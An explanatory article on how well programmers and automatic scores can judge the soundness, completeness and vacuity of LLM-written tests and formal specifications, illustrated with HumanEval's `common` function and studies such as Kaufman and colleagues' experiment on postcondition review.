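# Can programmers correctly check tests and formal specifications they did not write?

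## What does a programmer check when approving a test or a specification?

A specification is a checkable statement of what a program should do. The simplest kind is a single test, which pairs one input with the output the program should return. The most general kind is a logical contract, which constrains the output for every input the program could receive. Language models now write specifications of all these kinds, often in the same session as the code, and a programmer then reads them and confirms that they are right. How well programmers do this depends a good deal on what they have to check.

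### The running example

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with programmers that used `common`, a Python function from HumanEval. HumanEval is a set of 164 short problems that OpenAI published for measuring how well models write code. The English description of `common` is "Return sorted unique common elements for two lists," and two sample calls go with it. The lists [1, 4, 34, 653, 2, 5] and [5, 7, 1, 5, 653, 121] should give [1, 5, 653], and [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2] should give [2, 3].

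A sample call turns into a test almost unchanged:

```
assert common([5, 3, 2, 8], [3, 2]) == [2, 3]
```

An assertion, written with `assert` in Python, raises an error when its condition is false. The test oracle is the part of a test that determines whether the program's output is right, which here is the comparison with [2, 3]. Whoever approves this test only has to decide whether [2, 3] is the answer they want for these two lists.

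A postcondition is a condition that must hold when a function returns. Some of the participants in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment saw this one, which a GPT model had written (`l1` and `l2` are the two lists, and `ret` is the value that the function returns):

```
assert all(i in l1 and i in l2 for i in ret) and ret == sorted(set(ret))
```

The half before `and ret` requires every element of the returned list to occur in both inputs. The other half requires the returned list to equal a sorted copy of itself with repeats removed, which is true only if the list is already sorted and has no repeats. The postcondition is harder to approve than the test because it can act as the oracle for any input, so the reviewer has to consider every pair of lists.

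The most formal version is a contract in Dafny, a programming language that comes with a verifier, a tool that tries to prove mathematically that code meets its specification. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, discusses a contract that OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote for a near relative of `common`, a method that finds the elements two arrays share. That task did not ask for sorted output. With one symbol changed so that the contract does, and with the names from the Python version, it becomes:

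```
method Common(l1: array<int>, l2: array<int>) returns (ret: seq<int>)
  ensures forall v :: v in ret ==> InArray(l1, v) && InArray(l2, v)
  ensures forall p, q :: 0 <= p < q < |ret| ==> ret[p] < ret[q]
```

The keyword `ensures` introduces a postcondition, `forall` means "for every", and `==>` means "implies". `InArray(l1, v)` is a helper that is true when the array `l1` contains the value `v`. So the upper clause means that every value in the result occurs in both arrays. The lower clause means that each element is smaller than every element after it, so the result is in increasing order with no repeats.

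A function's contract consists of its preconditions, which must hold before the function runs, and its postconditions. `Common` needs no precondition, because the task makes sense for any two arrays. Koenig and Leino's *Getting Started with Dafny* includes a method that does need one. The method returns x + y and x − y, and its postcondition is that x lies strictly between the two. Dafny reports an error, because the postcondition fails when y is zero or less. Once the programmer adds `requires 0 < y`, the proof succeeds, and any code that calls the method must establish that y is positive. A reviewer therefore has to read the preconditions as well as the postconditions, because each precondition narrows the range of inputs that the guarantee covers. In the extreme case, no real input satisfies the preconditions and the specification is vacuous.

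An invariant is a condition that should hold on every execution. The reference code for `common` compares each element of one list with each element of the other and adds the matches to a set named `shared`. "Everything in `shared` occurs in both lists" is a loop invariant because it is true before the loops begin and after every pass. Dafny needs loop invariants because it cannot work out in advance how many times a loop will run. An approver can review them less closely than one might expect, because Dafny proves each one and a false one causes a failed proof. If the contract is right, it hardly matters how Dafny proved it. An invariant for a whole system needs closer review. In *Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (2026), a case study in online banking, the invariant is conservation, meaning that a transfer moves money without creating or destroying any. The bank wants this to be true, and no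 failed proof would reveal that the designers had picked the wrong condition.

### Verification and validation

Verification means checking that code meets a specification, by running tests or by proof. Validation means checking that a specification expresses what somebody wanted. Lecture slides from UC Irvine, which take their definitions from a 1984 article by the software engineer Barry Boehm, summarise verification as "Am I building the product right?" and validation as "Am I building the right product?" Boehm placed validation at the end of development, when the software is finished. The relevant sense here is closer to that in NASA's software handbook, where validation means evaluating artefacts to ensure that they define the right behaviours. That can happen before any code exists, and NASA's systems engineering guidance recommends asking the right-product question continually, while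 changing direction is still affordable.

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes three ways a machine can verify code, which differ mainly in how much they cover. Tests cover finitely many inputs. Runtime checks evaluate assertions each time the program runs in production and catch a violation when it occurs. A proof covers all possible inputs but requires a more elaborate specification. For `common`, a test runner would run the single test, Python would evaluate the postcondition on every call, and Dafny's verifier would check the code against the contract.

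Validation cannot be fully automated, because the intent exists informally, in natural language, while the specification is a formal object, and no algorithm can guarantee that the two agree (Lahiri, 2024). Type-checking a specification finds errors of syntax and type, but a contract free of both may still describe the wrong function (*Beyond Type-checking*, 2026). Somebody who knows what the function is for has to look at the specification. Lahiri's 2026 article goes further and treats the user as the only oracle for a specification.

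### The approval workflow

Several research groups have combined these pieces into a workflow for code that a model writes. A person makes a request in English, such as to find the elements that two lists share, sorted and without repeats. A model turns the request into a specification, which may be a handful of tests, a postcondition or a full contract. A person reads the specification and approves it or sends it back. A model then writes the code, and a machine tests the code against the approved specification or proves that the code meets it.

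TiCoder, a system that Lahiri describes, runs this workflow with tests alone. A model produces several candidate programs for one request. TiCoder searches for inputs on which the candidates disagree, and the user marks each proposed test "Yes", "No" or "Undef". Lahiri's example also uses the shared-elements task. In one proposed test, [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4] give [2, 3], and the user answers yes. In another, [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] give [2, 2], and the user answers no. The second answer shows that the result should have no repeats, which the request had left open, so TiCoder drops the candidates that keep them.

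With formal contracts, the work is divided differently. *Beyond Type-checking* separates three tasks: writing the contract from the English requirement, writing the code, and proving that the code satisfies the contract. *Trust the Spec, Not the Code* describes the person's part most fully. An AI reviews the specification and flags ambiguities, and the human resolves each one and decides what to control and what to leave to the AI. The next steps are a proof of the invariant, a runtime assertion, and then precise contracts for each operation in the formal notation Z. The AI then generates the code, which nobody inspects. If the specification is right, one can throw the code away and generate it again.

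Checking a contract is attractive because it is usually much shorter than the program behind it. But *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) argues that as AI agents get better at writing code together with proofs, the bottleneck becomes translating an informal requirement into the right formal statement.

In practice, the four steps don't always happen in order. The banking study finalized its Z contracts only after the code existed, and presents this lapse as evidence of how people work before the discipline becomes a habit. *AI for software engineering* (2025) argues that getting either the specification or the implementation right in one shot is essentially impossible, and recommends that people develop the two together, with AI proposing contracts and loop invariants. A reviewer working this way may well be checking the third or fourth revision of a specification, next to code that already passes it.

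However many rounds there are, the final check compares the code only with the approved specification, because a test runner or verifier does not take the English request as input. Any mistake the person lets through during approval therefore becomes part of the standard for the code. Koenig and Leino's guide to Dafny says that the tool proves that code matches its annotations, "assuming they are correct, of course!"

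*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sorting program whose specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this specification. The specifications of `common` shown above are also weak, meaning that they accept some wrong behaviour. An empty list has no elements that are missing from either input and none out of order, so a function that always returns an empty list satisfies both the Python postcondition and the Dafny contract. The test would have caught this function, though it would have passed one that always returns [2, 3].

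A successful proof does not reveal such defects. Amster and colleagues worked with 182 Dafny examples in which the English description and the contract disagree, and Dafny verified all of them. This result doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary work, because the examples come from CloverBench, which accepted only examples that passed verification.

### What the reviewer compares the specification with

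A request to review a specification can mean checking whether it matches the code or whether it matches what the reviewer wants. These two questions are easy to confuse because they usually have the same answer when the code does what the reviewer wants.

In the study by Kaufman and colleagues, each participant saw a function, its English description and a postcondition, and judged whether the postcondition accurately described the function's behaviour, assuming the code was correct. A separate rating covered how fully the postcondition described that behaviour. The assumption is sensible in an experiment, which needs an answer key, but it means that the code's actual behaviour is treated as the intended behaviour.

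In the approval workflow, programmers cannot rely on the code to judge whether a test or specification is right. Either the code does not exist yet, or a model wrote both from the same request and may have misread the request the same way both times. Lahiri's 2024 paper gives an example from a dataset that kept language model output only where Dafny could prove that the code met its specification. One task was to remove every element that has a duplicate, so that [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] becomes [1, 3, 4]. GPT-4 instead specified a method that keeps one copy of each value, which gives [1, 2, 3, 4]. The code provably met this specification, so a reviewer who only compared the two could truthfully have said that they matched. The dataset's creators compared the specification with the task description and its tests, and labelled it wrong.

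A machine can largely take over comparing a specification with code, by running the function on many inputs and checking whether the postcondition ever raises an error. A person still has to compare the specification with what people want. In some jobs, though, existing code is the best record of what people want. When a team migrates an old C program to Rust, an example that Lahiri's 2026 article mentions, the intent to capture is largely the old program's behaviour, so it is right to check the specification against the old code.

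Whichever comparison the reviewer makes, it can fail in two directions. A false approval is a person's acceptance of a wrong specification, and a false rejection is a person's refusal of a right one. The other postcondition for `common` in the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues shows how a false approval comes about:

```
assert ret == sorted([value for value in l1
    if value in l2 and ret.count(value) == 1])
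```

This postcondition builds the expected answer from the values in `l1` that also occur in `l2` and appear exactly once in `ret`, and requires the returned list to equal that answer. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the right answer is [1], but the expression builds [1, 1], so the assertion raises an error on a correct result. Both sample calls in the English description pass. One of them contains a repeated 5, but in `l2`, where a repeat doesn't change the expected answer. A reviewer who tries the postcondition only on the given examples will approve it. To reject it, the reviewer has to think of trying a repeated value in `l1`.

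The consequences of a false approval depend on the mistake. *From Natural Language to Verified C* (2026) describes two outcomes of a wrong specification: code that no proof can verify, or code verified only against a specification that is too weak. The postcondition with the `l1` fault is over-restrictive, meaning it rejects some correct behaviour. People will tend to notice it, because correct code fails and somebody has to find out why, unless an agent takes the specification as fixed and changes the correct code to match. The function that always returns an empty list causes no failure that would reveal the mistake.

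A false rejection loses a usable check, though the person can ask for another. In TiCoder, a "no" also removes candidate programs. A user who wrongly rejected the test in which [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4] give [2, 3] would therefore discard the correct programs too.

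## In what ways can a specification be wrong, and how is its strength measured?

A specification is sound if it never rejects right behaviour, and complete if it rejects all wrong behaviour. Many papers, including Kaufman and Murali's, use "correct" to mean sound. An unsound specification is over-restrictive, and an incomplete one is weak. Weakness varies in degree, so researchers usually measure completeness as the share of wrong behaviour that a specification rejects. The weakest specifications are vacuous, meaning that they rule out nothing or apply to no real input.

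Programmers can notice when a specification is too restrictive, because an assertion fails on a correct result or a proof of correct code fails. A specification that is too weak accepts incorrect code without any such warning.

One specification can have both faults. Kaufman and Murali give an assertion for `has_close_elements`, a function that should return True if any two numbers in a list are closer together than a threshold. The assertion raises an error if the function returns True but the list has no two unequal numbers closer together than the threshold.

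When the function returns False, the assertion passes whatever the list contains, so a function that always returns False would satisfy it. The assertion is also unsound, because it requires the two elements to differ in value when they only need to be at different positions. For the list [2.0, 2.0], the right answer is True because the two numbers are equal, but the assertion has no pair to compare and raises an error.

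### Scoring five specifications on one input

The function `common` provides a numerical example of this. For the inputs [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the right output is [1]. Five wrong outputs that a faulty program might return are [], [1, 1], [1, 4], [4] and [2].

Start with the requirement that every returned element is in both lists:

```
all(i in l1 and i in l2 for i in ret)
```

The specification accepts the correct output, [1]. It rejects [1, 4] and [4] because 4 is not in the first list, and [2] because 2 is not in the second. It also accepts the wrong outputs [1, 1], because both elements are shared, and [], because an empty list has no element that could break the rule. It therefore rejects 3 of the 5 wrong outputs.

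Adding `ret == sorted(set(ret))`, which requires the output to be sorted and free of repeats, gives the postcondition that some participants in Kaufman and Murali's experiment saw. The specification now rejects [1, 1], because the right-hand side is [1]. It still accepts the empty list, which equals its own sorted copy. The score is 4 of 5.

To catch the empty list, the specification has to say that nothing is missing:

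```
all(v in ret for v in l1 if v in l2)
```

The value 1 is in both inputs but not in [], so the three conditions together reject all 5 wrong outputs and accept the right one. They would work equally well on any other input, because only one output satisfies them for each pair of lists.

The specification `len(ret) >= 0` is at the other end. It is true of every list, so it accepts every wrong output as well as the right one.

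The faulty postcondition from the same experiment behaves differently:

```
ret == sorted([v for v in l1 if v in l2 and ret.count(v) == 1])
```

The specification rejects the correct output, [1], because the expression keeps both copies of 1 from `l1` and builds [1, 1]. It accepts [], because no value appears once in `ret` and the expression also builds []. It rejects [1, 1], because 1 appears twice and the expression builds []. It also rejects [1, 4], for which the expression builds [1, 1], and [4] and [2], for which it builds [].

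| Specification | Right output [1] | [] | [1, 1] | [1, 4] | [4] | [2] | Wrong outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length is at least 0 | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts | 0 of 5 |
| Every element is in both lists | accepts | accepts | accepts | rejects | rejects | rejects | 3 of 5 |
| The same, sorted and unique | accepts | accepts | rejects | rejects | rejects | rejects | 4 of 5 |
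| The same, with nothing missing | accepts | rejects | rejects | rejects | rejects | rejects | 5 of 5 |
| The `ret.count` postcondition | rejects | accepts | rejects | rejects | rejects | rejects | 4 of 5 |

The `ret.count` postcondition rejects as many wrong outputs as the sorted-and-unique one, so a completeness score alone would rank them equal. But for this input, the `ret.count` postcondition accepts only the empty list. An agent that kept it and repaired the code to satisfy it would have to make `common` return the empty list.

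### Faults in preconditions

Preconditions complicate the picture, because tightening one loosens the contract as a whole. Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Harness*, show a contract that a language model wrote for `changeCase`, a Java method that swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. The contract is in the Java Modeling Language (JML), a notation for annotating Java methods, and the verifier OpenJML accepts it:

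```
requires c >= 'A' && c <= 'z';
ensures (c >= 'a' && c <= 'z')
    ==> (\result >= 'A' && \result <= 'Z');
```

The postcondition requires only that a lowercase letter become some capital letter, so a method that returned Q for every character would satisfy it. The precondition is too strict, since it excludes characters such as + and ~, which the method handles correctly.

A too-strict precondition makes a method easier to verify but weakens the guarantee, because the proof doesn't have to cover + and ~. If the program checks the precondition at run time, a legitimate call with + raises a false alarm.

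A precondition that is too loose can make a correct program impossible to verify, because the program must then give right results on inputs that the task never allows. *Verus-SpecGym* describes a programming contest problem that guarantees that at least n − 1 of the n input rectangles share a common point. GPT-5.3 Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro both wrote preconditions that checked each rectangle's coordinates but left out this guarantee. Without it, nobody can prove that even a correct program's answer is right.

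### Soundness and completeness against a set of tests

Checking a specification against every possible behaviour would require knowing exactly what the user wants. The usual substitute is a set of tests, each pairing an input with a right output. Lahiri's 2026 article defines both properties in these terms. A specification is sound with respect to the tests if it accepts every pair. To measure completeness, one replaces each right output with wrong ones, called mutants, and counts how many the specification rejects:

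```
completeness = wrong outputs rejected / wrong outputs tried
```

The table above shows this calculation for one test and five mutants, with scores of 0, 0.6, 0.8, 1 and 0.8. Both checks need only inputs and outputs, so they can run before anyone has written the code.

The method goes back to Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, whose version does need code. They took the problems in HumanEval, each of which comes with a description, a reference solution and tests, and used an extended edition called EvalPlus that has about 775 tests per problem. A postcondition counts as sound if the reference solution satisfies it on every test input. For completeness they used wrong programs instead of wrong outputs:

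```
bug-completeness = wrong programs caught / wrong programs tried
```

A postcondition catches a wrong program if it fails on that program's output for at least one test input. For example, a version of `common` that keeps repeats returns the right answer on most lists and is wrong only on inputs such as the pair [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4]. A postcondition catches it by rejecting its output on one such input. Endres and colleagues computed the score only for postconditions that had passed the soundness check, so one like the `ret.count` postcondition could not score well by rejecting nearly everything.

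The source of the wrong programs matters. Traditional mutation testing makes them by changing an operator or two in a correct program. Endres and colleagues thought these changes were too small and mechanical to resemble real bugs, so they asked GPT-3.5 for 200 solutions to each problem and kept the ones that failed a test, which they called natural mutants. To get enough, they asked for 200 more with a deliberate error. After they dropped programs that failed the same tests as another, a typical problem had 55 left.

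Their GPT-4 results are dated, but they show a trade-off between soundness and strength. When the prompt asked for a postcondition covering the whole function, 63% of GPT-4's answers were sound, and the sound ones caught 85% of the wrong programs on average. When the prompt asked for only one aspect of the function's behaviour, 77% were sound, but the sound ones caught only 52%. Someone reviewing the simpler postconditions would therefore see fewer false statements but get a weaker check.

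A specification's strength also depends on the kind of condition it uses. Endres and colleagues sorted 900 of GPT-4's simpler postconditions by what they tested. Nearly half included a check on the result's type, such as whether it is an integer. This was the weakest category, catching 27% of the wrong programs. Conditions that required part of the result to equal a computed value caught 89%.

Misu and colleagues extend the test-based method to preconditions and report four scores for each contract. Two scores give the share of correct outputs the postcondition accepts and the share of mutated outputs it rejects. The other two give the share of valid inputs the precondition admits and the share of failure-causing inputs it excludes. For `changeCase`, the separate scores identify two repairs that a single score would not distinguish, strengthening the postcondition and loosening the precondition.

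### Contracts that nobody can run

A Python assertion is easy to test, because Python can evaluate it. A Dafny contract may contain `forall` over infinitely many values, or predicates that exist only for the verifier. Lahiri's 2024 paper gets around this by having the verifier do the testing. The method's body goes, and in its place stand statements that fix the inputs and assign one output. Here is a simplified version for the Dafny contract of `common`:

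```
method Common(l1: array<int>, l2: array<int>) returns (ret: seq<int>)
  ensures forall v :: v in ret ==> InArray(l1, v) && InArray(l2, v)
  ensures forall p, q :: 0 <= p < q < |ret| ==> ret[p] < ret[q]
{
  assume {:axiom} l1[..] == [1, 1, 2];
  assume {:axiom} l2[..] == [1, 4];
  ret := [1];
}
```

If Dafny proves the postconditions for this body, the contract accepts [1] as the output for these inputs. To measure completeness, the tester changes the last line and hopes that the proof fails. With `ret := [2]` it should fail, because 2 is not in the second list. With `ret := []` the postconditions are true, and the contract turns out to be weak. (In practice the body also needs a few redundant assertions about single array elements, which help the prover find the element that `InArray` asks for.)

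Lahiri ran this on GPT-4's shared-elements contract, with the arrays [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10]. The contract accepted the right result, [4, 5], but also accepted [4] alone and [5] alone, so its completeness score was 0.6, although human reviewers had labelled it strong. The fault is Dafny's one-way implication `==>`, which only requires every element in the result to be shared. Changing it to `<==>` ("if and only if") adds the nothing-missing condition, that every shared element must be in the result.

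Failed proofs are hard to interpret with this method, because a verifier can fail either when the statement is false or when it cannot find a proof of a true one. Lahiri argues that the second is unlikely here, since the contract has already passed on the right output and only one concrete value has changed. That is plausible for simple contracts but less so for others. The tool checked 64 of the dataset's 153 specifications. Many of the rest failed because of crude parsing, but two other obstacles are more fundamental. Recursive definitions have to be unrolled once for each array element, and Dafny limits the unrolling. A contract with an "exists", such as the condition that a number is not prime, requires the verifier to find the divisor itself.

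Misu and colleagues deal with the ambiguity by trying to prove both that the contract accepts the output and that it rejects it. They score only the cases where one of the proofs succeeds. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how much undecided cases can matter. Models wrote specifications for HumanEval in Rocq, a proof assistant, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview then tried to prove that each specification accepted the right outputs. The best score, for Gemini's own specifications, was 28%. But the same prover completed the proofs for all the tests on only 30% of the specifications that the researchers had written and reviewed by hand. The 28% is therefore a lower bound on the share of Gemini's specifications that were good, and we can infer little from it about how many were bad.

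### What the scores miss

The value of a score against tests depends on how good the tests are. The faulty `ret.count` postcondition counts as sound if it is measured against only the two sample calls that come with `common`. Endres and colleagues read 900 postconditions to check how often a faulty one passes in this way. With the large EvalPlus test sets, about 1% passed every test but were wrong, all on one problem where the tests had no negative inputs. HumanEval's original, much smaller test sets would have produced 7% false positives for GPT-4. Tests can also be wrong. In one of the Dafny tasks that Lahiri checked, a test gave 25 as the cube of 5, so a correct contract failed it.

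Completeness depends on the mutants in the same way. Suppose the table above had tried only [1, 4], [4] and [2]. Requiring that every element be in both lists would then have scored 3 of 3, and nothing would have shown that this specification accepts the empty list. Random changes tend to have this problem. Lahiri's 2024 tool adds a small number to an integer, flips a Boolean, or drops or inserts an array element, and people and models rarely make mistakes like these. His later article says that mutations should reflect natural mistakes, and figures from Endres and colleagues support this. GPT-4's simpler postconditions caught 52% of all the wrong programs but only 40% of the natural ones. A score based on artificial bugs will usually overstate how strong the specification is.

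The completeness score can also be too low. When a task allows several right answers, an output labeled wrong may be right, and a good specification loses points for accepting it. This is one reason to treat completeness as a fraction and not expect every sound specification to reach 1.

Some measures of strength count detections that the specification did not make. FormalBench, a benchmark of Java methods, mutates the code, runs the verifier on each faulty version and counts every failure as a detection. Misu and colleagues examined the detections behind 55 of these scores and found that only 27% came from a postcondition that rejected the faulty code. The others were timeouts and unrelated failures in the mutated programs. Even an empty postcondition for `changeCase` scored 0.09.

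Misu and colleagues checked these scores against human judgement by having two experienced Java programmers rate 100 verified contracts without seeing the scores. The researchers' pass mark, at least 0.75 on both postcondition scores, matched the raters' judgement for 67 of the contracts. Most of the disagreements came from contracts whose precondition rejected valid inputs, a fault that the pass mark does not count directly. So the automatic scores are good enough to compare models and tools, but much less reliable for judging a single contract.

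All of them also rely on existing code to represent what the user wants. Endres and colleagues use the reference program, and Lahiri uses the tests. If whoever wrote the tests misread the request, a specification with the same misreading will score perfectly.

### Vacuous specifications

A specification can be vacuous in several ways, and some are hard to spot by reading it. The simplest is a postcondition that any output would satisfy, like `len(ret) >= 0`. *Path2Spec* (2026) found a model-written contract that guaranteed only that an integer result lies between the smallest and largest integers Java can represent.

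An implication whose condition never holds is harder to spot. For example, "If `l1` is empty and shares a value with `l2`, then `ret` contains that value" looks like a sensible requirement about an edge case, but any code satisfies it because an empty list shares no values.

Contradictory preconditions have the widest effect, because they disable every postcondition at once. If a contract for `common` required `l1` to be longer than `l2` and `l2` to be longer than `l1`, no input would qualify, and Dafny would prove any postcondition for any body. Contradictions are rarely this obvious in practice. *Checking Specifications*, a guide from Certora, which makes verification tools for smart contracts, describes a specification whose statement about the balance of address 0 conflicts with a requirement in the contract's own code. Neither is wrong alone, but together they leave the verifier with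 no starting state, so every rule passes.

Hardware engineers met this problem long before language models wrote specifications. In model checking, a program explores the states that a chip design can reach and tests whether a formula holds in all of them. A typical formula is "every request is eventually followed by an acknowledgement". It holds if the design always acknowledges requests, but it also holds, vacuously, if a bug stops any request from ever being made. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) recounts a report by Beer and colleagues, at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa, that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new design. They also reported that a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the design's surroundings. The 20% comes from engineers' first attempts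 on hardware, so it isn't an estimate for contracts that language models write today, but it does suggest that specialists regularly write vacuous specifications and don't notice until a tool detects them.

Beer and colleagues detect vacuity by checking whether some part of the formula makes no difference to the result. For example, one replaces "an acknowledgement follows" with something impossible and runs the check again. If the formula still passes, no request ever occurred. Certora's tool does a similar check on program specifications. It adds `assert false`, a statement that fails on any input that reaches it, to the end of each rule. If the rule still passes, no input reaches the end. This check takes little effort and doesn't require knowing what the user wants, so it is one of the few parts of validation that a machine can do alone. It covers little, though, because a rule needs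 only one reachable input to pass it. Certora's guide recommends mutation testing for measuring how much a specification covers.

These checks need a system to run the specification against. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* extends the idea to specifications written before any design exists. It calls a specification inherently vacuous if one can simplify it without changing its meaning, and shows that such a specification passes vacuously in every system. The implication about the empty list is an example, since it means the same as "true".

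### How often models write faulty specifications

The best evidence on ordinary code comes from *POSTCONDBENCH* (Zhang and Zhai, 2026), which had five models write a set of postconditions for each of 420 Python and Java methods from 121 open-source projects. A set is sound if the project's own tests run without violating any postcondition. It is complete if it is sound and catches all of the method's mutants, about 24 on average. Completeness is a much harder standard than an average score, since a set fails if it misses even one mutant.

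GPT-5 wrote sound sets 48% of the time and complete ones 26% of the time, compared with 63% and 21% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Claude's sound sets were more often weak, with two thirds missing at least one mutant, compared with a little under half of GPT-5's. These figures average over prompts that showed the model the code, the English comment, or both. The prompt closest to the approval workflow gave only the comment. With that prompt, GPT-5's sets were sound 43% of the time and complete 18% of the time, and Claude's were sound 59% of the time and complete 15% of the time. Both models date from 2025 and stronger ones have since come out, so the newest models probably fail less often than these rates suggest.

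Zhang and Zhai examined 50 of the unsound sets and found that 54% misused the specification language, for example by referring to a value that does not exist yet when the method starts. Such contracts usually fail to compile or crash at once, so most would never reach a reviewer in that form. Another 34% required something that neither the code nor the comment supported. In one case, the comment described a function that removes repeated and trailing underscores from a name, but the model's postcondition also ruled out leading underscores. If that share held for both models, between an eighth and a sixth of all the sets they wrote had this fault. This fault is more worrying for a human reviewer, because the postcondition runs, reads well and is plausible.

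Of the 50 weak sets that Zhang and Zhai inspected, 78% were weak because their postconditions constrained the return value too little. They often checked its type, its range or a special case but not the main computation. In an example from *Verus-SpecGym*, a task asked for pairs of numbers with no common factor above 1, and GPT-5.3 Codex wrote a postcondition that the two numbers not both be even. That postcondition accepts (3, 6), even though both numbers are divisible by 3.

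The choice of mutants also affects these rates somewhat. Dropping half of the mutants written by a language model raised the share of GPT-5's sets that were complete from 25.5% to 26.5%. Dropping all the model-written mutants raised Claude's share from 21% to 29%. The models ranked in the same order, and the gap between the shares of sound and complete sets remained large.

Misu and colleagues had six language models and two older tools write JML contracts for Java methods, and OpenJML verified 14,936 of them. Of these verified contracts, 22.7% had no postcondition, and only 35.6% reached the pass mark of 0.75 on both postcondition scores. The problem was worst with Houdini, one of the older tools, which fills in templates and deletes whatever the verifier refutes. Houdini had the highest rate of verified contracts, but contradictory preconditions accumulated because a verifier never refutes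 a precondition. In 90.7% of its verified contracts that had a postcondition, the precondition rejected every valid input.

Several of the six models were old by 2026, so a later experiment in the same paper is a better guide to current tools. It tested Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-6.1 Sol with access to a verifier. Codex produced verified contracts for 74% of 120 methods from FormalBench, but the contracts also reached the pass mark for only 25% of the methods. When Misu and colleagues also let the agent see its contracts' four scores, measured on separate tests, the 25% rose to 41%. These contracts describe existing code with the method's name removed, so the experiment measures how well a model captures what code does, which is easier to check than what a person wants.

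A high verification rate can even coexist with almost no specifications. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 write Dafny programs for HumanEval with a published prompt. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the samples, but 94.7% of the accepted samples had no `ensures` clause (postcondition). The prompt's examples had no postconditions either, so the result is better evidence of what a verification rate can hide than of what Claude can write. They also tested a system that always requires a postcondition referring to a separately written specification. With that system, 11.5% of the verified programs in one set of Rust tasks and 14.8% in another still failed hidden tests. Some of these failures may have other causes, but most likely the contract had accepted a wrong result.

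Error rates are lower when tests have already filtered the contracts. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) compared contracts by Claude Opus 4.5 for 110 programs with expert solutions, after checks against test cases had exposed many weak postconditions. Four programs still had a fault. One postcondition was too strong, and three preconditions were too loose. *AuXSpec* (2026) reports a similar pattern for two smaller models trained to write specifications. Its reviewers read 100 specifications that an automatic evaluation had accepted and found ten errors, all in the preconditions. Test cases mostly show the correct output for a valid input, so they are unlikely to reveal that a contract accepts an invalid one. Reviewers of contracts that have passed such tests should probably spend more time on the preconditions than their length suggests.

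A model that writes a specification while looking at faulty code may describe the faulty behaviour instead of the intended one. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gave models an English requirement and a C program that violated it, then examined the specifications that wrongly accepted the program. In most of these, the model had followed the program instead of the requirement, and fewer were simply too weak. For GPT-5.5, the model had followed the program in 82% of these cases. A specification that describes the bug accepts the wrong output and may also reject the right one, so it can be both too weak and too strong.

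## How well do programmers judge assertions written by a language model?

In the 2026 experiment that supplied the two postconditions for `common`, Kaufman, Murali, Brun and Endres asked participants to judge whether postconditions were correct. Participants recognised 74% of the correct postconditions as correct, but only 49% of the incorrect ones as incorrect.

### The experiment

Kaufman and colleagues chose 26 functions from HumanEval and, for each, took one correct and one incorrect postcondition from a collection that Endres and colleagues generated with language models in 2023. They gave 86 Python programmers ten items each. Each item paired a function with one postcondition, sometimes with a comment explaining it. Participants judged whether the postcondition was correct, assuming that the code was, and rated its completeness and their own confidence.

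The participants were aged 18 to 42, and two thirds of them worked as professional developers. Most had between one and ten years of programming experience, used Python often and had written at least a few assertions. Kaufman and colleagues received 106 submissions and kept the 86 that met their criteria, which included passing three attention checks. They also discarded 18 of 737 responses because the participant spent less than 20 seconds on the item.

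Every result should be read in light of how the experiment defined "correct". A postcondition was correct if it was sound on the test inputs, so every incorrect one was over-restrictive. A weak postcondition counted as correct however little it ruled out, and participants who accepted one were marked right.

### Accepting too much

Programmers answered correctly 73.9% of the time when the postcondition was correct and 49.0% of the time when it was incorrect. The odds of a right answer were therefore about 2.8 to 1 for correct postconditions and 0.96 to 1 for incorrect ones, which gives the odds ratio of 2.94 that Kaufman and colleagues report.

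Participants rejected 49% of the incorrect postconditions and 26% of the correct ones, so they could tell the two apart to some extent, but they leaned towards accepting. Guessing would have led them to reject about half of each. If correct and incorrect postconditions had been equally common, participants would have accepted about 62% of them and judged about 61% correctly.

Kaufman and colleagues noticed this gap during their early analysis, and the hypotheses they had registered in advance were all about comments. Unplanned findings deserve some suspicion, because researchers who make enough comparisons will find some differences by chance. But this gap is 25 percentage points (p < 0.001), and a 2012 experiment on machine-generated invariants found the same asymmetry, so I don't think it is due to chance.

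### Five functions compared

The results behind the averages varied widely between functions. Kaufman and colleagues published separate figures for the three functions with the largest gap between the two success rates and the two with the smallest. Here the figures are converted into the share of participants who accepted each postcondition.

| Function | Accepted the correct postcondition | Accepted the incorrect one |
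|---|---|---|
| `common` | 92% | 90% |
| `has_close_elements` | 77% | 82% |
| `match_parens` | 18% | 18% |
| `choose_num` | 61% | 40% |
| `any_int` | 82% | 25% |

For the top three functions, participants gave nearly the same verdict on both postconditions. They accepted both for `common` and `has_close_elements`, and rejected both for `match_parens`.

The incorrect postcondition for `common` is convincing because it has a counterpart for every word of the description, "sorted unique common elements". It calls `sorted`, takes values from `l1` that are also in `l2`, and requires `ret.count(value) == 1`, which looks like the uniqueness condition. But `ret` is the returned list, and a correct returned list contains every shared value exactly once. The condition is then always true and filters nothing out, so any shared value repeated in `l1` is also repeated in the expected answer. Checking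 that each requirement is present does not reveal this fault. The reader has to try a repeated value or notice that `count` is applied to the returned list.

The assertion for `has_close_elements` that Kaufman and colleagues print has a similar flaw. It goes wrong when the two closest numbers are equal, which is an easy case to forget.

The 92% who approved the correct postcondition for `common` got the point, although it accepts a function that always returns an empty list.

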